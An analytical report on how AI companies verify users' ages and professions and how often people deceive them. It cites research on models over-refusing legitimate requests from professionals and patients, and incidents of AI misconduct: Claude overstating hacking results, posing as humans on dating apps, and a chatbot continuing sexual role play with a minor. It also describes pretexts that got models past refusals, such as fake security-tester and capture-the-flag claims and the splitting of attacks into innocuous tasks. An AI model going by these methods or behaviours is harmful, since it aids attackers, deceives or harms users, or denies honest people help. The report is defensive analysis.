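ChatGPT estimates a user's age from how they use their account. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, verify applicants' identities and ask what work they do. Neither company lists a site visit among its application steps, although site visits exposed two of GAO's three sham companies. In an ordinary conversation, the model usually has only what users say about themselves.

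### Predicting age in ChatGPT

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses how long an account has existed, what times of day its owner is active, how they use it over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about. The prediction can override a stated birth date, so a 15-year-old who signs up as 19 may still be placed in the tier for minors.

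That tier has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it covers anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. It reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content promoting extreme dieting, and sexual or romantic role play. ChatGPT is also not supposed to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

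Some of these changes give children a reason to pose as adults even if they have no interest in adult content. If a teenager seems to want a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT for Teens can steer them to a study mode that works through the problem step by step, so a student with an essay due the next day may prefer the adult version.

When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer version. This could partly answer Ofcom's objection that age prediction identifies children too late. But OpenAI does not say whether a new account with an adult birth date counts as incomplete information. If it doesn't, a child who lies about her age at sign-up gets the adult version until her behaviour suggests she is a child.

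If the software wrongly places an adult in the teen tier, they keep their account and can prove their age through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI doesn't offer this check to every account, but any adult can use it if a new age prediction has moved them out of the adult version. The mistake is therefore a minor inconvenience for most honest adults, so it is easier for OpenAI to treat uncertain cases as teens than it is for a site that turns people away entirely.

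Once Persona has verified a user's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so adults aren't repeatedly mistaken for minors. But if an older brother takes the selfie for his sister, as one Australian boy did on Snapchat, the mistaken verification also turns off the software that might have noticed a child using the account.

Neither the launch announcement nor the help page gives an error rate for teenagers classified as adults or adults classified as teenagers. OpenAI publishes tests of how its models respond to under-18s on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. Those tests measure how well the protections work for teenagers in the teen tier, but not how many teenagers are in the adult tier.

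Other chatbot companies restrict minors more than OpenAI does. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults, and *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, a note from the research firm Forrester, lists underage use among the reasons Anthropic may ban an account. A teenager whose age is discovered therefore loses some features on ChatGPT, the main attraction on Character.AI, and possibly all access to Claude, which gives teenagers more reason to lie about their age on the stricter services.

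### OpenAI's tiers for security work

A model that can find a hole in a company's network is useful both to the company and to anyone who wants to break in. OpenAI therefore runs a trusted access scheme for security work, which it now calls Daybreak. OpenAI describes these levels:

| Level | Who can have it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Secure code review, patching and other everyday work, with normal safeguards |
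| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as malware analysis |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | A newer and more capable security model |

Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because malicious users could use it to greatly strengthen their attacks. OpenAI is similarly cautious with its general models. For example, Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red approval.

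The step from Blue to Red matters much more than the step from standard to Blue, at least for the riskiest requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 percent.

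OpenAI screens requests with separate software before the model answers, and it also trains the model to refuse some requests. Blue removes the screening but not the model's refusals. An impostor who gets into Blue therefore gains little help with these advanced requests, although the test doesn't show how much easier Blue makes less advanced attacks. An impostor who gets into Red gains help with almost everything the test covers.

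Approved users still face limits. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) listed credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems among the activities its safeguards would still block for them. The current rules also restrict users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

Permission is hard for a model to check, because the same command can be a routine test or a crime depending on whose server it runs on. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also trained it to be more cautious about users' intentions. Staying within a set scope should keep the model out of neighbouring systems, but it offers less protection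 against a user who falsely claims to own someone else's network.

### Security keys and stolen accounts

Before OpenAI checks an individual's identity for Blue, the applicant needs a paid plan, two secure ways of signing in, and a physical security key, a small device holding a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Anyone who later turns off the extra security can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

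Organisations go through a separate process. To use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface, they must also connect from internet addresses on an approved list.

These measures address the problem banks have with accounts that are stolen or sold. A thief who steals only a password cannot sign in, and an approved user who wants to sell access may have to hand over the key as well. But a security key shows only that the person signing in has it. The approved user could still be an impostor or have bad intentions.

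The initial check can also fail without anyone lying. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, revoked access for the affected individual Blue accounts, and told their owners to reapply. Its notice does not give the number of accounts or explain the fault.

### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for government ID in April 2026. The company says it does this to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Users can get a request when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what Anthropic calls routine integrity checks.

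To verify their identity on Claude, users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital IDs and student cards. Persona runs the check, as it does for OpenAI, and allows several attempts because many failures come from blurry photos or poor lighting.

Forrester expects the checks to deter some hackers and make it easier to track users. It also warns that people may move to AI companies that don't check identity, or run a model on their own computers. Anthropic can't monitor models run that way.

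### Who gets Claude Mythos?

Anthropic first kept Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the public and gave it to organisations that protect critical software through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained that a wider release would need safeguards that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) describes it as the company's most powerful model for wider use, with some safeguards.

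On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three access tiers for security professionals. Its public models still block most cybersecurity work. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set out what each tier adds:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit |
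| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. All three also prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage, and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule catches only attackers who reveal their intent.

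To apply for Defense Access, an individual shows a photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic does not list a professional certificate or employer's letter among the requirements, and it aims to decide within two days. So it verifies the applicant's name but seems to rely mainly on their own description of their profession. The hacker from the first section could apply with his real passport and a made-up job. This would be risky because Anthropic would know who he was, and it normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

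Red Team Access requires much stronger evidence. A testing firm must show, for example, a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Faking this evidence would take longer than renting an empty office, but someone could still buy or infiltrate a genuine firm.

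Proof that each test is authorised is weaker. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see each approval. Applicants also attest to their own security controls, such as background checks on staff. These are self-declarations, though Anthropic has verified the organisation making them and can remove it from the programme.

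Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. It may reject an organisation in any tier because someone could divert the capabilities or because a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they may pass the capabilities on. A firm needs separate approval to test a client's systems, so it can't automatically use its access on behalf of customers Anthropic hasn't vetted.

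### Access for biologists

For biology, OpenAI relies more on institutions. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, was first available in April to selected customers such as Amgen and Moderna. These customers had to be doing legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security and governance. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now also describes a way for academic labs at US universities to get access.

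OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes a separate tier for organisations that want to use its general models for biology. Applicants must describe themselves and their planned work, and OpenAI uses this information to screen out those without a legitimate scientific need. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions, OpenAI also considers biosafety and security controls.

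An institution may know whether a researcher's project is real, control who enters the laboratory, and notice if someone starts ordering unusual materials, none of which a passport check can do. But approving a university does not establish what each of its researchers intends, and a dishonest employee has already passed the hardest check.

Anthropic's security programme doesn't relax its biology safeguards. Users with Red Team Access face the same biology safeguards as any other user, so lying to the reviewers about a security job doesn't help someone get around them.

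### "I am a nurse"

Most conversations don't involve an application for special access. A user might write that she is a nurse and ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. The answer could help a nurse treat a patient or help someone else plan an overdose.

Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. In the January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic therefore tells it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the danger is so great, but it can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

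The surrounding evidence matters too. Claude may be more forthcoming about maximum doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but Anthropic reminds it that people pose as professionals to get round its safeguards. Under an earlier version of this guidance, which became public in late 2025, Claude should generally answer a user who says they are a nurse, unless something makes the claim implausible or the business running the service has asked for more caution. Claude can be more willing to answer if the business says its users are hospital staff, and should be less willing if told to treat everyone as an anonymous member of the public.

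OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also assumes by default that users mean well. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model may withhold help it would otherwise give. No claim about the user's job is enough to obtain the most dangerous material, such as detailed instructions for making a biological weapon.

Both companies therefore give less weight to what users say about themselves as the possible harm grows. This seems sensible, but a false claim can still change the answer to many requests of moderate risk.

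### Does lying shift the responsibility?

Anthropic's earlier guidance defends trusting people's claims about themselves partly on the grounds that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any harm. By this reasoning, Claude has acted reasonably if it did its best with a sensible reading of the information it had, even if that information later proves false.

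The argument has some force because a helper has to act on the information available, and a liar falsifies that information to get help that the helper would otherwise refuse. If a pharmacist filled a convincing forged prescription, we would mostly blame the forger. Refusing everyone who might be lying would also deny help to honest nurses.

The argument that users who lie are responsible for the result is about blame, and it doesn't protect the victim. Someone poisoned with the help of an AI's answer is no better off because the poisoner lied to get it. The argument fails most clearly when a user plans to harm herself, because she is also the victim and holding her responsible protects nobody.

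Believing a claim limits harm only to the extent that the claim is likely to be true. That depends on how often honest and dishonest people make it:

odds that a claimant is honest = odds that any asker is honest × (share of honest askers who make the claim ÷ share of dishonest askers who make it).

Suppose 1,000 people ask about the painkiller. Of these, 900 are nurses and 100 would use the answer to hurt someone. Half of the nurses mention their job, and five of the other 100 falsely claim to be nurses. Of the 455 people who make the claim, only about 1 percent are lying, so a model that answers them is right to do so nearly every time.

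Now suppose word spreads that the claim works, and 90 of the 100 dangerous askers use it. About 17 percent of the people who say they are nurses are now lying, compared with the 10 percent of all askers who are dangerous, so the claim has become a slight reason for suspicion. Each of the 90 liars is as much to blame as each of the original five, but a model that still accepts the claim helps 18 times as many dangerous people.

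Holding people responsible for lying can still reduce harm indirectly if they expect consequences. Identity checks therefore have an advantage over an unverified claim in a conversation, because someone with an anonymous account has much less to fear.

A company's safety case is its argument that its safeguards keep risk acceptably low. The table compares what each design establishes with what a safety case would require.

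| Design | Evidence used | What it proves | What the safety case needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT age prediction | Account activity and stated age | That the account looks like an adult's or a child's | The user's real age |
| ChatGPT age check | Live selfie, ID or both | The actual or apparent age of the person who took the check | The age of whoever uses the account afterwards |
| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Identity check and physical security key | Who applied, and that whoever signs in has the key | Honest purpose and permission to test the system |
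| Daybreak Red | Review of the organisation, its work and its security | That OpenAI has approved the organisation | Honest purpose and permission for each test |
| Anthropic's Defense Access, for individuals | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie, and a description of their work | The applicant's identity | A real security role and honest purpose |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Business checks, plus accreditations, certificates or past work | That the organisation does security testing | Honest staff and permission for each test |
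| OpenAI's biology schemes | Information about the institution, its controls and its plans | That the institution appears legitimate and well run | Each researcher's honest purpose |
| Model rules on unverified claims | The user's statement and its context | Only that the user made the claim | That the claim is true and the purpose harmless |

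## How often are AI services deceived about their users?

Nobody has published a figure for how often people successfully lie to AI services about who they are. Anthropic and Google have described attackers who posed as security testers or students, and Anthropic has counted tens of thousands of accounts opened under false identities. But these are only the lies the companies discovered, and neither company gives the number of attempts.

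Researchers can calculate rates from experiments because they decide how many requests to send. In the experiments described here, posing as a professional seemed to help in medicine but often backfired in security and law.

### Attackers who said they were testers

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

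In addition to the pretext, the group used software that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so Claude rarely saw the evidence that would have exposed the lie. Anthropic says monitoring eventually detected the group because its activity was sustained, but this happened only after the attacks had begun.

The details of Anthropic's account are hard to check, including its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let another security team look for the same attackers. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the group may have gained less from its lie than the volume of activity suggests.

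Google's best example shows the effect of a pretext more directly, because the same actor asked for help with and without one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an actor linked to China who asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to find weaknesses in a system the actor had already broken into. Gemini declined. The actor then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, where people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave useful help. The actor later used the same story for other tasks, including phishing.

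This is still one anecdote. The actor may have changed more than the cover story, and a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Google does not say how many other actors tried a similar story and failed.

An Iranian group told Gemini that it was working on a final university project or writing a paper. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't say how often this worked. The Iranian group also revealed its server's address and encryption key by pasting in a script that contained them, and Google used these to help disrupt the group's operations.

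A business can also misrepresent itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks, Claude posed as more than 4,700 of the people on the apps and talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud, so asking Claude to judge each request more carefully would probably not have helped much.

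### Does claiming a profession change the answer?

Claiming a profession, which any hacker could do, may make models less likely to answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students wrote while defending computer networks in a US competition. The models refused 21.8 percent of the requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the rest.

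The students chose when to mention authorisation, and may have done so mostly for requests that sounded dangerous. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the task, Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove the claim, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. But if models sometimes change their answers at random, retrying refused requests would lower the rate even if the claim had no effect. Judging by the published rates, only about 135 requests mentioned authorisation, and the models refused about 30 of them. The three models tested date from 2024.

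*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in law with a cleaner experiment. The researchers gave four small models 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as violence and crime, then repeated them with a sentence about the user's job added. Three of the models refused more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or to work for a supreme court. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without a claim and about as many with one.

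The size of the effect varied widely between models. When Kucherenko and colleagues used 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, the supreme court claim raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate in English from 18.8 to 69.0 percent. Gemma 4 refused less than 1 percent of the time with or without the claim. All four models are small enough to run on an office computer, so the results may not apply to the leading models.

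Both studies used only legitimate requests, so they measure false refusals, not whether a false claim would help someone with a harmful request. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them. If so, claiming authorisation might make a hacker's request less likely to succeed, but models would also refuse honest professionals more often.

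In medicine, questions got more complete answers when they came from a doctor. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 22 pairs of clinical questions, each with a patient's version and a doctor's version. In one pair, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, cannot find anyone to prescribe more, and knows that stopping suddenly is dangerous. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked on a patient's behalf, it gave one all five times.

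Gringras listed the steps a good answer should include and marked those that a model's safety training might discourage. On the marked steps, models scored 13.1 percentage points lower for patients than for doctors. On the other steps, he found no significant difference. This suggests that the models could give the full answer but left out the riskier parts when responding to patients.

The profession may not explain the whole gap, because the doctor's version also used more technical language, and at least one clinical detail differed in every pair. A liar could copy the language too, so the combined effect may better show what a convincing impostor would gain. But Gringras deliberately chose situations where models tend to be overcautious, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary medical questions.

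Stating a respectable purpose may make little difference when the request itself reveals the problem. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers rewrote requests for help with misconduct so that the stated goal was to improve a document rather than mislead people. Across eight models, the refusal rate fell from 44.2 to 41 percent. With only 13 rewritten requests, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about six.

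### Does stating an age?

Telling a model that it is talking to a child can make its answers safer, but sometimes only if the age is specific. *MinorBench* (2025) first told models to act as a chatbot for children, and most still answered many questions about sex and drugs. Safety scores improved sharply only when the instructions said that the child was 12. The instructions also varied in how much guidance they gave about what to refuse, so the age may not account for all of the improvement.

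Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, found that models clearly told that a user is a teenager still often give unsuitable answers when a request sounds innocent. They tested six models with questions about subjects such as alcohol and sex, and with requests for film and television recommendations. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to the questions, but it gave them to 80 percent of the requests for recommendations, often suggesting titles rated for adults. The gap between the two rates was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

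The models seemed to respond more to the wording of the request than to the user's age. When the researchers changed one word so that the supposed teenager asked for an "explicit" film, most models gave fewer unsuitable answers, mainly because they refused more often.

Misra and colleagues did not test the same requests without the teenage label, so their results do not show how much a teenager would gain by claiming to be an adult. If a model recommends the same films with or without the label, the safeguard has already failed and a teenager gains nothing by lying.

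A chatbot may also ignore a user who truthfully states their age. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' use of companion chatbots, quotes a user whose chatbot continued sexual role play after the user said they were underage. One account can't show how often this happens, but no age check would prevent it.

### Adults posing as teenagers

Researchers have tested ChatGPT's teen version by posing as teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after the new version launched in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, but on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without setting off an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026)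 describes one tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about hurting herself without any alert reaching the parent's account.

These failures are serious, but they happened on accounts set up as teenagers', so they don't show how many teenagers ChatGPT mistakes for adults. OpenAI's own tests don't show that either. An adult tester would struggle to measure it, because OpenAI's software looks at how people use their accounts over time. A proper test would need real teenagers who had given adult birth dates and then used ChatGPT normally for weeks.

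*Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors also used fake teen accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. In all these tests, adults claimed to be younger than they were. There is little reason to design a chatbot's age check to stop that, so the tests' success is almost no evidence of how easily a child could pass as an adult.

The opposite mistake, placing an adult in the teen version, should be easier for OpenAI to count because adults have a reason to correct it. OpenAI gave no error rates at launch, but it could report how many users it moved to the teen version and who later proved they were adults. That count would be a minimum, since it would miss adults who didn't notice the change or didn't want to take a selfie to prove their age.

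### Thousands of false accounts

The largest numbers concern people who lied about their employer and location. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

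None of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions too. This lends some support to Anthropic's account, although Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse.

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave account numbers for four of them:

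| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak |
| Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 771,000 exchanges in ten days |

The number of accounts is a poor guide to how much a company obtained. Zhipu averaged about 2,800 exchanges per account over ten days, and Moonshot averaged about 56 requests. A service that halved the number of fraudulent accounts could still lose as much if each remaining account made twice as many requests.

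The February figure of 24,000 accounts covers three companies' campaigns, while the September figure of 3,500 covers one company at its busiest, so the drop is not evidence of progress. Alibaba also had a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and quickly moved its traffic to another pool when Anthropic banned them. Adding up the figures would not give a reliable total either, because some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

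### Why resale defeats a check at sign-up

Many people who misrepresent themselves to AI companies buy access from someone who already has an account instead of opening their own. Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, found resellers offering access to leading models at 70 to 90 percent below the normal price. One reseller pooled accounts that came with free credit and sent each customer's requests through them. A mistake in its setup revealed that it had 881 users. Okta found more than half a dozen such services, and says the Chinese-language market seems much larger than the English-language one.

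A check at sign-up, even of a passport, establishes at best who opened the account. A reseller passes the check once, or pays someone else to, and its customers are never checked. In one of Anthropic's September cases, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

Stricter checks make each account more expensive to obtain, but a reseller can spread the cost across customers. If a verified account costs $100 and serves 50 customers before Anthropic bans it, that adds only $2 per customer.

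Stolen access is even harder to catch at sign-up, because the account holder may be honest. Software usually connects to an AI model using an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. Criminals steal these keys from companies or find them in published code. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim pays for the attacker's usage, which appears under the victim's name.

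Some users may not know they are using Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. That customer had not lied to Anthropic and had probably never thought about its rules.

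Criminals can also trick honest people into completing an identity check for them. According to Anthropic, one group sent victims to fake verification pages that passed the victims' details to a real check. Once the victims had verified their identities, the criminals took over the sessions. The documents were real and the check worked as intended, as with bank accounts that change hands.

Banning an account may not stop the people behind it. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities. For requests that Claude would refuse, the platform used more permissive models.

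### Has an outsider reached a vetted tier?

The closest thing to a known case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a small group had been using it without permission. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's practices to work out where the company kept the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to the day Anthropic announced the programme.

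The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. It did not confirm in those statements that the group had gained access.

If the report is right, the group bypassed the vetting with help from someone who had legitimate access for another reason, so nobody had to pose as an approved organisation. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how well Anthropic examines applications. It suggests that vetting customers is of limited use if people can reach the same model through a contractor's login.

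Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and failed. As part of this effort, the criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal did steal keys for ordinary models from an AI company and used them in further attacks.

None of these cases involves an impostor who got a false application approved. Perhaps nobody has succeeded, or perhaps successful impostors look like ordinary approved users, as they did in the US records on radioactive material. Anthropic's September report also could not have included anyone who lied to get into its current tiers for security professionals, because those tiers date only from October 2026.

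### Cases without a count of attempts

Published cases can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate, because they don't show how many people lied or how many of those were accepted. They include only people whom the company accepted, later caught and chose to write about.

An invented example shows how misleading a count of cases can be. Suppose 1,000 people lie to each of two services:

| | Service A | Service B |
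|---|---|---|
| People who lied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly accepted | 100 | 500 |
| Later caught | 80 | 50 |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 50% |

Service B has a much weaker check, but it would report fewer cases because it catches so few of the people it wrongly accepts. For the same reason, a yearly rise in reported cases could mean that more people are lying, that checks have got worse, or that the company has got better at catching liars.

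Anthropic's September cases are also unrepresentative by design. The company says they are the most notable and novel examples it found and "aren't typical misuse." Readers therefore can't use them to judge, for instance, whether false job claims are more common than stolen keys.

In a more systematic search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. This suggests that people who evade an access restriction often want something harmless. But the search covered only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, so it cannot show how many people disguised themselves well enough to be missed.

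Okta, by contrast, reports attempts but not how many succeeded. At one AI video company, it counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses between June 2023 and July 2026. If a company published both attempts and confirmed successes, outsiders could calculate a minimum rate, though the data would still miss undetected liars.

A low success rate per attempt may not offer much protection. Anthropic watched one AI company send Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the few techniques that had worked to launch a much larger campaign.

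### Why the strongest models hardly appear

Anthropic says that only one of its September misuse cases, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The rest used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which had weaker safeguards against some kinds of misuse.

Stronger safeguards may explain part of this. Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. In biology, a researcher planning bird flu experiments did all the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models because the safeguards on stronger ones blocked such requests. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave the researcher only limited help.

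But attackers also had less opportunity to misuse the strongest models. The September cases cover nine months, from December 2025 to August 2026. Fable came out only in June, so the public could not use it for about two-thirds of that time, and Mythos was available only to approved users. Fable would have appeared in far fewer cases than Opus even if attackers had liked both equally.

Anthropic's statement also covers only the misuse it found. The company warns that skilled actors can hide their intentions behind requests that look beneficial. An impostor approved for security work would be especially hard to detect, since genuine testers also ask about attack tools and malware.

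Attackers also did serious damage without the strongest models. Using models that Anthropic offered to the general public, one criminal group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. A political hacker, apparently working alone, got into the internal systems of at least 14 organisations. Restricting Fable and Mythos may have kept these attackers from doing worse, but they didn't need to pass a check for either model to do this damage.

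## When does an imperfect check still reduce harm?

A check can be worth having even if many people get past it. Its value depends on how much damage one person can do after getting through, whether the people it stops are the dangerous ones, and whether those people can get the same thing elsewhere. Because of these factors, even a check that stops nine in ten people can leave a serious risk.

### The speed-limit argument

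After reports that Australian children were still on social media despite the ban, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant compared the ban to a speed limit. She said in eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that speed limits are "not a failure because some people speed," since roads are still safer with them. She expects compliance to rise as norms settle and thinks the full effect may take a generation.

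Dunn (2026) argues in *The social media ban won't work. It's still a good thing* that speed limits change how people drive even though many British drivers break them. He cites government figures that 44 percent of cars exceed 70 mph on uncongested motorways and 76 percent of drivers break the limit in the average 20 mph zone. As evidence that the limits still have an effect, he points to the Isle of Man, which has no limit on its out-of-town roads and where people are twice as likely as in England to die or be seriously injured in a road accident. The comparison is weak because the island's roads differ from England's in other ways too.

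The argument doesn't depend on the Isle of Man. A driver who does 35 mph in a 30 mph zone might have done 45 without the limit, so the limit can make him less dangerous even though he breaks it. Similarly, a 14-year-old who has to borrow her mother's tablet may spend one hour a day on TikTok rather than three. A survey question about whether she used TikTok in the past week would not detect that reduction.

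But compliance with the ban may not rise. Australia penalises only the platforms, so a child who stays on one risks no penalty, unlike a speeding driver. Slowing down also makes a driver safer even if nobody else does it, whereas a teenager who leaves a platform while her friends stay may just miss out. Compliance seems to have fallen so far, with the estimate by Bursztyn and colleagues dropping from about 25 percent to 5 percent in two months. South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reports that by June the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought the ban was too easy to avoid.

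The companies that sell age checks make a broader version of the argument. Their trade association, AVPA (2026), wrote in reply to an open letter from more than 400 academics that no safeguard achieves perfect compliance and that public policy aims to reduce harm. Some bars check ages carelessly, but people don't take that as a reason to abolish the drinking age. AVPA also thinks that keeping adults out of children's spaces is more important than keeping children out of adults' spaces, and that keeping out even some potential groomers reduces the risk of abuse.

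The academics worried that such a check would give people a false sense of security. This could cancel the benefit only if the check is poor or the misplaced trust is extreme. If a check keeps out half of the groomers, total abuse rises only if each of the others commits more than twice as much as before. If it keeps out nine in ten, each of the others would have to commit more than ten times as much.

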